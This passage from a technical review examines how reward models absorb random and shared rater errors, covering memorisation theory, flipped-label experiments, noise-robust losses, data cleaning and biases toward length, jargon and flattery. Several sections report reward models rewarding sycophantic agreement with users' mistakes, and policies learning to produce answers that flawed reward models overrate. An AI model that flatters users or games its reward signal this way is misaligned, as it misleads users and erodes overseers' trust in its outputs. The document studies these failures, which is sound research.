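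Averaging over many rules doesn't remove the problem either. In *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026) find the same worst-case curve for one family of learners that spread probability over many rules. They also prove that full Bayesian prediction can do as badly as the worst case on the λ = 1 curve, whatever fixed prior it places on the noise rate. Setting λ above 1 is equivalent to using a prior that favours high noise rates more strongly as the number of labels increases, whereas an ordinary Bayesian prior does not depend on the amount of data.

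### When the noise model is correct

The two-part code assumes that a label is equally likely to depart from the rule whatever the comparison. Grünwald and Langford's examples all violate this assumption. In the version with trivial features, for instance, a learner could combine many of the features to predict where the good rule will be wrong.

If the assumption holds, the ordinary two-part code works in the long run. Its error at λ = 1 falls to η for any given source and any language that can express the true rule. The running example satisfies the assumption by design.

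But Zhu and Srebro point out that however many labels a developer collects, the error is still above η by a fixed amount for some combination of source and language, even though the true rule is short. They prove that this worst-case error is at most 2η(1 − η) in the limit, but don't know whether it reaches that bound. They also leave open what happens on either side of λ = 1 when the noise model is correct. The near tie in the running example suggests that small changes in λ around 1 could matter a great deal.

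### The smallest network that fits every label

Reward models are neural networks, which aren't trained by searching through programs. Harel and colleagues prove a parallel result for networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. Among networks of a fixed depth of at least 16 layers, their learner picks the one that fits every label with the fewest weights. The error again approaches 2η(1 − η) for random noise and has a limit of at most 1 − 2^(−H(η)) for arbitrary noise.

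The proof builds a network from two parts. One part copies a small "teacher" network that computes the true rule, and the other stores the errors in about mH(η) weights. Two more layers flip the teacher's output wherever the second part indicates an error. The second part is a pseudo-random correction like Manoj and Srebro's, but Harel and colleagues construct it explicitly, so building the network doesn't require a doubly exponential search.

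The same error levels hold for a network chosen at random from all those of a given size that fit the labels, even if it has far more weights than there are labels. Setting one number per neuron to zero switches off the neurons that the small construction doesn't need, and their weights can then take any value. Networks that contain the construction are therefore common enough among the random ones for the bound to hold. Random choice favours simple functions in this way, without an explicit preference for them, because more settings of the weights produce them.

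The theorem is hard to extend to realistic weights. With Q possible values per weight, the bound on error for arbitrary noise becomes roughly 1 − Q^(−H(η)). For 16 values, this guarantees better accuracy than a coin toss only if η is below about 4 per cent, far less than the usual rates of disagreement between raters. The theorem also requires layers wider than about m^(3/4) neurons, which Harel and colleagues concede may be impractical. *Deep lifts* (2026) has a related result for networks that predict numbers, where an adversary shifts some of the training labels by a limited amount. The error bound stops falling at a level proportional to the share of shifted labels.

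### Which assumptions fail for reward models

All the results on fitting every label require that no case appears with two different labels. Datasets such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which keep several raters' verdicts on each pair, break this condition wherever the raters disagree, because no function of the answers can match both verdicts. Taking a majority vote would make the labels consistent, but it would also change the noise rate.

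Even with one label per pair, a reward model may be unable to fit every label. It gives each answer its own score, so if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. The pseudo-random correction can flip any verdict separately, but a reward model has to change an answer's score, which affects every comparison that includes that answer. This could limit memorisation when raters rank many answers to one prompt, but it offers little protection when each answer appears in only one comparison.

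The theorems also assume that the labelled cases are independent draws from one source. Comparisons from one ranking are not independent, because a single misreading can make several of them wrong. Counting them as separate labels overstates the evidence for whatever pattern they show.

The exact figure of 2η(1 − η) requires errors to be equally likely on every comparison. If the error rate varies between comparisons, only the upper bound holds. A bias that raters share is not noise of this kind, since a short rule can predict it. Reward model training also starts from a pretrained language model and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, rather than searching for the shortest program or the smallest network. It may stop before fitting every label.

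Finally, the theorems concern average error on new cases from the same source as the training data. Developers use a reward model to train a language model, which then produces answers unlike those the raters saw. A correction that wrongly raises the score of one answer in a thousand hardly changes the average error. But training favours high-scoring answers, so the language model may learn to produce the answers that the reward model overrates.

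## Do neural reward models learn random label errors, and what reduces it?

A neural network will learn nearly all the random errors in its labels if it trains on them for enough passes. It usually learns the general rule first, so developers can stop training before it learns much else. The theorems about the shortest fitting program assume that the learner fits every label, so they describe what long training might produce. Even in a short run, random errors shrink the gaps between scores and make the rankings less reliable, and ordinary accuracy tests barely detect these effects.

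### Rules first, exceptions later

Standard deep networks can memorise a whole dataset even when its labels are random. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), this early finding showed that existing theories of generalisation couldn't explain deep networks. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns from the correctly labelled examples first, and only later fit the labels that contradict those patterns. According to the review in *Shape of Thought* (2025), this bias towards simple patterns comes from gradient training, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, and it extends to the pretraining of language models.

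The running example of 1,000 labels suggests why. Training on the 750 labels that follow the rule moves the weights toward it. Training on the 250 random errors moves them away from it, but the errors have nothing else in common, so the net effect is that of 500 labels that follow the rule. The network can learn an individual error only once it has fitted the other labels so well that they hardly change the weights any more.

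*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (November 2026) measured the two phases in small networks trained with 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the labels corrupted. After five passes over the data, the networks gave the original, correct label for 96, 96, 94 and 83 per cent of the corrupted examples respectively, and had memorised at most 3 per cent of the wrong labels. After 200 passes, they had memorised 96 to 98 per cent. Accuracy on clean test data peaked between the third and sixth pass, then fell. The two highest noise rates have no equivalent in preference data, because a comparison has only two possible labels and flipping more than half of the labels would reverse the rule.

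Language models also learn the general rule before they memorise label errors. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on sums, some of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answers to nearly all the mislabelled sums (5485 in this example), although they had never been shown those answers. They then memorised the wrong answers, and by the end of training they reproduced almost every label, right or wrong, while still getting new sums right.

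That last result differs from the prediction for the shortest program that fits the data. These models seem to have stored their errors more like the long but nearly harmless list of exceptions than the shorter pseudo-random correction. Arithmetic may be an unusually favourable case, because the rule is exact and the model can train on many sums.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the opposite order, with models learning wrong answers to arithmetic problems before right ones when every update used the whole training set. It suggests this happens because one wrongly labelled example can change the model more than one correctly labelled example. The gap was wider when errors were rarer, and larger models memorised faster. Developers normally update reward models on small batches, so this result may not apply to them, but it shows that whether a model learns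 the rule first depends on how it is trained.

### What a single pass changes

In a single pass, the network trains on each comparison only once, so it can't lower its loss by memorizing labels from an earlier pass. Each loss therefore measures how well the network predicts a new label, as in the prequential code. A wrong label still changes the weights, but only once, and training on other labels can undo the effect.

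With plenty of data, a single pass leads toward scores that match the raters' choices, errors included. Suppose the score gap between two answers would be Δ without errors, and that raters flip a share η of labels at random. The trained gap Δ′ then satisfies

σ(Δ′) = (1 − η)σ(Δ) + ησ(−Δ).

For any η below one half, Δ′ has the same sign as Δ, so the better answer still scores higher and only the size of the gap changes. At an η of 25 per cent, a gap of 3 shrinks to about 1, and a gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.5.

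Training for a single pass doesn't prevent overfitting if the comparisons overlap. OpenAI's InstructGPT team found that their reward model overfit after one pass over shuffled comparisons, because each ranked answer appeared in several of them. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for one prompt together.

### What reward models memorise

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured memorisation in reward models directly, using two datasets, PRISM, with about 58,000 comparisons, and Community, with 137,000. For each dataset, the same model, based on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, was trained on 25 different subsets. Each comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from five. Memorisation was measured by how much more probable the rater's choice became when the comparison was in the training data.

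Most comparisons needed little memorisation, because the reward model predicted them well whether or not it had trained on them. It memorised most when the rater's choice went against the general patterns it had learned. In PRISM, it favoured longer and more compliant answers on unseen comparisons, so it had to memorise cases where the rater chose a refusal or a very short answer, sometimes a single word. It also memorised choices that went against its ranking of the 21 language models that had written the answers.

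Some of these exceptional labels are probably slips. Others must be sound judgements, since a one-word answer is sometimes the best one. The measurement can't distinguish the two, and neither can the reward model, because both kinds of label contradict its rule.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the model memorised comparisons where memorising was least necessary, those in which a rater had scored the two answers far apart. Training on such a comparison made the model much more confident about it, but the model was hardly better at predicting such comparisons when it hadn't seen them. They think the safest way for the model to lower its loss is to widen the gap between answers it already ranks correctly. They would prefer it to memorise only close and difficult comparisons. Their estimates are rough because five held-out runs per comparison leave a lot of variance, but a larger model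 showed the same overall pattern.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers measure the damage from random label errors by flipping a known share of labels and retraining. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* with four preference datasets and reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their peak accuracy. Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

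That description is too generous for the lower figures. If a model's peak accuracy is 70 per cent, random guessing would score 50 per cent, which is 71 per cent of the peak. A model that kept 79 per cent of its peak would be about 55 per cent accurate and would have lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The 79 per cent figure comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of dialogues. On UltraFeedback, which has AI-generated labels, every model kept at least 93 per cent of its peak accuracy.

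Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities moved toward 50 per cent as they flipped more labels. The formula for Δ′ predicts this shift. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so the probabilities can move much closer to 50 per cent before accuracy falls.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured both effects on HH-RLHF with two models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Flipping 10 per cent of labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between scores halved when 16 per cent of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger. The formula predicts that a gap of 3 should halve at about 15 per cent and a very small gap at 25 per cent. The smaller model's result falls within this range, but the larger model's gap took more flipped labels to halve than the formula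 predicts.

The effect of label errors also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu flipped the labels on either the 30 per cent of comparisons with the largest margins or the 30 per cent with the smallest. Flipping the clear cases left the signal largely intact, but flipping the close ones nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because people contradict themselves most often on close comparisons. But neither kind of flip is random like a slip, since Wu flipped every comparison in the chosen group and a short rule could therefore describe the errors.

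Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain why tolerance varies between datasets. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods, which skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons, using its own probabilities as scores. Their theorem covers a limited number of training steps. If the model's internal representations separate the two kinds of example well, errors on new cases stay close to zero until η nears one half. If the separation is poor, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, training needs four times as many examples at an η of 25 per cent as with clean labels, and 25 times as many at 40 per cent.

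Im and Li tested this by training Llama models for two passes on statements that did or didn't express a given attitude. The models stayed accurate at higher noise rates for "willingness to make acausal trades", which they separated well, than for "desire to remove safety precautions". An instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model was more robust than the untuned version, and a 3-billion-parameter model was the least robust. These tasks are much simpler than judging two long answers, so models probably won't tolerate the same noise rates on ordinary preference data.

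### From the reward model to the policy

Developers train a language model, called the policy, against the scores. Shrinking all the scores uniformly would do the policy limited harm, and is easier to repair than damage to the ranking. If every gap between scores halves, the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point counts twice as much relative to the scores, and developers can compensate by halving the penalty.

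Wu tested the ranking by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selecting the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model trained on unflipped labels then scored the selected answer. The selected answers got worse as the share of flipped labels rose, which would not have happened if the flips had only made the gaps uniformly smaller. At 50 per cent, the selected answers were no better than answers picked at random. The corrupted reward models' own scores for the selected answers still rose with the number of answers available, so a developer looking only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

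Small changes in accuracy can hide larger changes in ranking. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the smaller model reversed its preference on 11 per cent of comparisons, but accuracy barely fell, so many of the reversals must have corrected wrong rankings. Flipping half the labels made them pure noise, but the model apparently still learned a systematic preference, since its scores followed answer length more closely than they had with clean labels.

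In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how label errors affect a policy. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and used it to label pairs of answers, adding errors at rates from 5 to 50 per cent. They then trained a 770-million-parameter language model on the labels with DPO and recorded how often its answers beat those it gave before DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations. At error rates below 30 per cent, adding another 10 percentage points of errors reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model's answers at an error rate of 45 per cent, but made them worse at 50 per cent.

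Gao and colleagues also found no significant difference, at the same η, between flipping all labels with equal probability and flipping them more often when the two answers were close. Wu's result seems to conflict with this, but Wu ran a different test, reversing all the closest comparisons. That teaches the model the wrong preference on those comparisons instead of leaving it uncertain.

A natural response to noise is to regularise more, as in the two-part code with a larger λ. Gao and colleagues tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model and a higher dropout rate, which randomly switches off more of the network during training. The stronger penalty generally didn't help, and more dropout did significant harm. Neither method penalises the length of a rule, so these results don't contradict the theorems, but they show that restraining learning in general can hinder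 a model from learning the rule as much as from learning the errors.

### Subtracting the expected errors

If a developer knows η, a modified loss can cancel the effect of random flips on average. Let Δ be the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the loser, and let ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) be the ordinary loss, with a natural logarithm. We want a corrected loss c whose average over possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Whichever answer is truly better, this requires

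(1 − η)c(Δ) + ηc(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ)
(1 − η)c(−Δ) + ηc(Δ) = ℓ(−Δ).

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − η and the lower one by η, then subtracting, gives

c(Δ) = [(1 − η)ℓ(Δ) − ηℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2η).

The subtracted term is the expected contribution of flipped labels. Dividing by 1 − 2η restores the scale, but the method breaks down as η approaches 1/2 because the divisor approaches zero.

| η | Weight on the recorded label | Weight subtracted for the opposite label | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
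|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | 0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 40% | 3 | 2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 100 times |
| 49% | 25.5 | 24.5 | 2,500 times |

As η approaches one half, the correction becomes a small difference between two large numbers, and chance variation in the labels is much larger than that difference. The last column is 1/(1 − 2η)², the same factor that Im and Li found. At exactly one half, the formula divides by zero. No other formula could do better, because the labels then contain no information about which answer is better.

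The corrected loss also has a problem at moderate noise rates. For the Bradley-Terry loss, ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ, so the formula simplifies to

c(Δ) = ℓ(Δ) − ηΔ / (1 − 2η).

The loss on a single label thus falls without limit as the gap grows. If a network can fit each comparison separately, it can keep lowering the corrected loss by memorising every label, including the wrong ones, with ever larger gaps. The correction cancels errors only when the network has to treat many comparisons alike, so it needs to be combined with a short training run or some other limit on memorisation.

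A wrong estimate of η distorts the gaps. Suppose 75 per cent of the labels on one kind of comparison favour answer A. If the developer assumes an η of 10 per cent, the corrected probability for A is (0.75 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 81 per cent. An assumed η of 20 per cent raises it to 92 per cent, and 25 per cent raises it to 100 per cent, which requires an infinite gap. At 30 per cent the formula gives an impossible probability of 112 per cent, and no finite gap minimises the loss.

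Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that tolerates overestimates:

−log[σ(Δ) + aσ(−Δ)], where a = η/(1 − η).

This loss can't fall below zero or rise above −log a, so a single label can't dominate training. With an η of 25 per cent, a label that contradicts the scores by 5 points has an effect of 0.013, compared with 0.993 under the ordinary loss. Labels that contradict the scores by about half a point have the largest effect, 0.27. Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution stays the same even if the assumed noise rate is too high, as long as the assumed rate is below one half.

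The proof assumes that one answer is always truly preferred, so every minority label is an error. If three quarters of raters sincerely prefer A and one quarter sincerely prefer B, assuming an η of 25 per cent turns a real division of opinion into certainty that A is better. Labels that contradict what the model has learned also have little effect, which is a drawback for rare judgements. When a model has learned to favour compliance, a correct label favouring a refusal is indistinguishable from a flipped label and gets almost no weight.

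*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains an extra network module to estimate the probability that a label was flipped from the content of each comparison, rather than assuming that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Raters are known to make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others, which supports this approach. But a module that learns which labels are surprising can't determine from the labels alone which of them are errors.

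### Stopping early

Early stopping ends training after the network has learned the rule but before it learns many exceptions. The developer can find this point without clean labels. Harel and colleagues' conversion for random noise implies that accuracy against noisy held-out labels rises and falls with true accuracy, so the two peak at the same time. But if raters share a bias, measured accuracy could keep rising while the model gets worse.

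Limiting how much of the network can change has a similar effect. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that LoRA and similar methods, which train a small set of weights instead of the whole model, are generally more robust to label noise of 20 to 60 per cent. They attribute this to these methods' limited capacity to memorise.

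With both methods, the model loses whatever it can learn only late in training. Verhoeven and colleagues' results suggest that this includes valid choices of short answers and refusals. A held-out test would barely show the loss. If such cases make up 2 per cent of comparisons, getting them all wrong lowers accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and a developer might accept that in exchange for fewer memorised errors elsewhere.

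### Removing suspicious labels

Raters can't be relied on to catch their own mistakes. Wu asked 50 people to choose between answers and explain their choices, but 200 times showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed the swap only 9 per cent of the time, and many defended the swapped answer with reasons taken from its text. Developers therefore use other models to look for errors.

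The oldest rule is that labels which still have a high loss early in training are probably wrong, since networks fit correct labels first. Filtering by this rule can remove correct labels for rare judgements. Suppose raters label 10,000 comparisons with an η of 20 per cent, and a partly trained model has learned a rule that is right in 9,800 cases and wrong in the other 200. A filter that removes every label contradicting the model will remove 1,960 errors and 160 correct labels. Fewer than 8 per cent of the removed labels were correct, but they were all the correct labels on the 200 exceptional cases. The 40 labels that remain on those cases are all wrong, and the filter keeps them because they agree with the model.

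Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, remove close comparisons instead. They train an initial reward model on all the data, then keep the comparisons with the largest score gaps in either direction. To check that small gaps indicate doubtful labels, they had GPT-4 judge 512 comparisons 12 times each. In the fifth with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half the comparisons, and 83 per cent of its verdicts matched the original labels. It was less consistent in the fifth with the smallest gaps. Reward models trained on the remaining data predicted their own accuracy better, and the policies trained with them improved. But the filter removes the subtle judgements and leaves the easy comparisons, for which Verhoeven and colleagues think reward models already use too much of their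 memory.

Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods under the same conditions in *Clean First, Align Later*. They cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
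| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove labels with the lowest score gaps | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep only complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removal by majority vote did best on all four datasets. It also helped in most tests with other base models and training methods, but with one alternative to DPO, it reduced the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.92 to 4.31.

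The poor results for flipping suggest that many of the rejected labels weren't simple reversals. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the rejected comparisons from HelpSteer2, they found many bad prompts, such as bare greetings and vague questions, and some correct labels. Selecting complex prompts, which ignores the labels, also improved three of the four scores. So part of what looks like removing rater errors may be removing uninformative comparisons.

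Yeh and Li point out that without a ground truth they can't measure how many correct labels a method removes. A majority vote protects against one model's biases, but not against biases that all six share. If all six score refusals too low, the vote will go against a rater who correctly chose one. The reward model that scored the results could have the same bias, in which case removing the correct label would look like an improvement on the benchmark.

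### Comparing a label with its neighbours

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine filtering and training in a method called SelectiveRM. Optimal transport matches one collection to another so that the total distance between matched items is as small as possible. Here the collections are the recorded labels and the reward model's current predictions. The distance between a label and a prediction grows if their answers differ in meaning or if the label and the predicted score disagree. A label therefore has a close match if the model gives similar answers a score close to that label.

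Pan and colleagues let the method leave a fixed share of labels unmatched, because mistaken labels would still affect training if it had to match every one. It drops the labels that are hardest to match, and they recommend setting the share close to η. The model updates on the remaining matches, makes new predictions and repeats the process, so a label dropped in one round can return in another.

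The experiments with SelectiveRM used ratings of single answers, reduced to high or low labels, some of which were then flipped. On clean test data, ordinary training gave a mean squared error of 0.083 for HelpSteer and 0.089 for PKU-SafeRLHF. SelectiveRM lowered these to 0.063 and 0.057. The best of 15 other noise-handling methods reached 0.066 and 0.062, so most of the gain did not require optimal transport. Language models trained against the resulting scores were somewhat safer. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the safety score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

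The only part trained in the experiments was a small network on top of the fixed output of an existing reward model, which had already learned much about quality. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels are more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones. This assumption will often fail when a correct label depends on one detail. For example, two medical answers may be nearly identical except for the dose, and a rater who notices that one dose is dangerous will give a label that contradicts its neighbours.

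### Letting raters say how much better

Developers can also collect more information with each label instead of discarding labels. Preference labels in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 have seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses these ordinal labels by dividing the range of possible gaps between two responses' scores into seven intervals. The model learns the boundaries between intervals along with the scores. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the gap falls in the interval the rater chose. For a label of "slightly better", this loss is lowest when the gap is small, whereas the ordinary loss always decreases as the gap grows.

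The most successful version, which uses mirror-image boundaries for the two answers, had the highest average in 7 of 12 comparisons with five other methods on two benchmarks. With a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The average score gap on those errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Some of that drop may only reflect a smaller score scale, because the method penalises large boundary values, which keeps the scores close together.

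Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the labels. Moving every label by one level made almost no difference, since the boundaries can move too. With 25 per cent of labels replaced with random ones, the model performed as well as it did with clean data, and at 50 per cent it still learned something useful. These percentages are not comparable with flip rates, because a label drawn at random from seven levels favours the wrong answer only three times in seven. Replacing a quarter of the labels therefore reverses about 11 per cent of them.

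Ordinal labels don't require the developer to discard rare judgements. A rater who sees a dangerous dose can mark the safer answer as significantly better, and the loss then trains the model to give that answer a much higher reward. A rater who misreads an answer can give an equally strong label, but for many mistakes the rater is likely to be hesitant, and a wrong label marked as only a slight preference does less damage than the same mistake in binary data.

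### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one, called the student. This tests whether the student copies errors it is able to avoid. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the test and measured how much the student closed the performance gap between its weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 closed about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. Reward models usually closed only about a tenth. For example, if the supervisor were right 65 per cent of the time and the strong model could reach 75 per cent with correct labels, closing a tenth of the gap would bring the student to 66 per cent.

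When the reward models were much more capable than their supervisor, they began to overfit its errors within a single pass over the data. Training for only one pass protects well against random flips, which share no pattern and largely cancel out. A weak model's errors are more consistent because it tends to misjudge similar answers in similar ways, so a strong student can learn to predict them on new comparisons.

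## Do mistakes that raters share count as signal?

In a two-part code, a shared mistake counts as signal when a rule describing it saves more bits than it takes to state the rule. This does not depend on whether the raters would stand by the pattern on reflection. Reward models have learned several such patterns, including preferences for long answers, agreement with the user, confident wording and lists.

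### What a clause has to save

In the example of 1,000 comparisons, the 250 exceptions to the 60-bit rule followed no pattern. Suppose instead that the rule states exactly what the raters value, but some of the exceptions come from a shared liking for long answers. (These numbers are invented, and no published study appears to make this calculation for preference data.) In 100 of the comparisons, the other answer is at least twice as long as the one the rule favours, and the raters choose the longer answer in 65 of them.

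A program could extend the rule with a clause that chooses an answer if it is at least twice as long as the other. Suppose this clause takes 20 bits. It corrects the program's output on 65 labels and makes it wrong on 35, so the number of exceptions falls from 250 to 220.

Recording the exceptions among m labels takes about mH(η) bits, where H is the binary entropy. A clause of k bits therefore shortens the whole description if

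m[H(η before) − H(η after)] > k.

Here H falls from 0.811 to 0.760, or by about 0.051 bits per label. Over 1,000 labels, the clause shortens the description of the data by about 51 bits and takes 20 bits to state, so including it in the model reduces the total from 876 bits to about 845. With 200 labels in the same proportions, the reduction would be only about 10 bits, so the clause would be left out and the mistakes would still be treated as noise. The clause reduces the total only when there are more than about 391 labels (20 / 0.051).

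The longer rule matches 78 per cent of the labels instead of 75, so a test on new labels from the same raters would show an improvement. But its accuracy against what the raters value falls from 100 per cent to 90. It picks the worse answer in all 100 affected comparisons, whereas the raters did so in 65. The rule exaggerates their bias because it can give only one verdict per comparison, and the majority's verdict matches more labels.

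A smaller bias can pass the threshold in a larger dataset. A 20-bit clause must remove about 13 exceptions to pass, which is 1.3 per cent of 1,000 labels but only 0.013 per cent of 100,000.

### More labels from the same raters

Suppose a developer asks several raters which of two answers is better and takes the majority's choice. On an ordinary pair, where each rater errs independently a quarter of the time, the majority of 11 raters is wrong 3 per cent of the time. On a pair where each rater has a 65 per cent chance of choosing the worse answer because it is longer, the majority of 11 is wrong 85 per cent of the time. With 101 raters, the majority is almost never wrong on the ordinary pair and almost always wrong on the other.

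Adding new pairs has a similar effect. With 100,000 labels in the same proportions, the length clause saves about 5,100 bits, so a developer who allowed 1,000 bits of slack would still have to include the clause.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a version of this for reward models with unlimited data. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they compare pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting the mistake. If the Bradley-Terry formula can represent the raters' choices, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, are positive.

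Agreement can win a majority of raters on most pairs and still score lower than correction. If raters favour agreement by 55 to 45 on nine pairs in ten, but favour correction by 95 to 5 on the tenth, the average log-odds for agreement is slightly negative. Raters' firm rejection of the worst flattery can therefore outweigh their mild liking for flattery in general.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the bias toward agreement, because the structure of the signal causes it. More labels with the same bias wouldn't remove it, but labels from better-informed raters might. Existing reward models also differ widely in how often they reward agreement with a mistaken user.

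### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces length bias from the labels to the finished language model on three datasets. The labels in WebGPT come from people comparing long answers to questions, those in Stack from upvotes on technical answers, and those in RLCD from prompting a language model to write a better and a worse reply. The table adds the number of bits the rule "choose the longer answer" would save on its own, calculated from the share of labels it matches.

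| Dataset | Comparisons | Longer answer preferred (%) | Bits saved by the rule | Correlation of score with length | Answer length before and after RLHF (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 19,600 | 55.7 | 180 | 0.72 | 100, 230 |
| Stack | 100,000 | 59.6 | 2,700 | 0.55 | 203, 257 |
| RLCD | 40,000 | 63.1 | 2,000 | 0.67 | 59, 94 |

A 20-bit rule would easily pass the threshold on all three datasets. The WebGPT labels favour length least, yet the reward model trained on them follows length most closely. That model was also the least accurate of the three, at 61.5 per cent, so it may have relied on length because it had learned little else. The pattern suggests that the model exaggerates the preference for length in its labels, although a percentage of labels and a correlation are not on the same scale.

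Singhal and colleagues then removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, and accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, barely above guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

More recent reward models can have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded correct answer (about 480 words). An older model scored near chance when the answers were similar in length but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Fein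 and colleagues did not test raters on these answers, so the experiment can't show how far either bias differs from people's own.

### Lists, jargon and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people and models directly. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. The model then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models and three AI judges rated the same kinds of pairs.

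The models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4 per cent of the time on average. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. A feature's presence correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, but the difference in sign matters more, because it means that people, on average, slightly disliked the features the reward models favoured.

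Part of this bias could have come from the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, labellers chose the structured answer in 65.5 per cent of the pairs where only one answer had structure. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. At those rates, a 20-bit clause would save more bits than it adds after about 280 such pairs for structure and 3,600 for jargon. The reward models' strong preference for jargon looks like an exaggeration of a weak pattern in the labels. However, some of the gap may arise because the people who judged the rewritten answers were not the ones who labelled the training data, and because a single added feature is easier to notice than one among many.

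The results for structure and flattery are less clear. Reward models preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and mostly on the same pairs. They also chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on about 40 per cent of the pairs. So the reward models matched people's overall liking for flattery without learning when people like it. The AI judges, however, chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

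### Agreement and confidence

Agreeing with a user's factual mistake is much more harmful than flattery. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The five models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24, 31, 43, 58 and 63 per cent of cases. The three lowest rates belong to models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which developers still use for RLHF.

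Shapira and colleagues found a similar tendency with a different design. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, but scored the correcting answers higher on most prompts.

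Neither experiment measured raters, but there is separate evidence that raters have this bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues found matching the user's beliefs to be among the best predictors of people's preferences. AI judges can have the bias too. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model fitted to an AI judge's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the judge followed a written constitution that explicitly discourages it.

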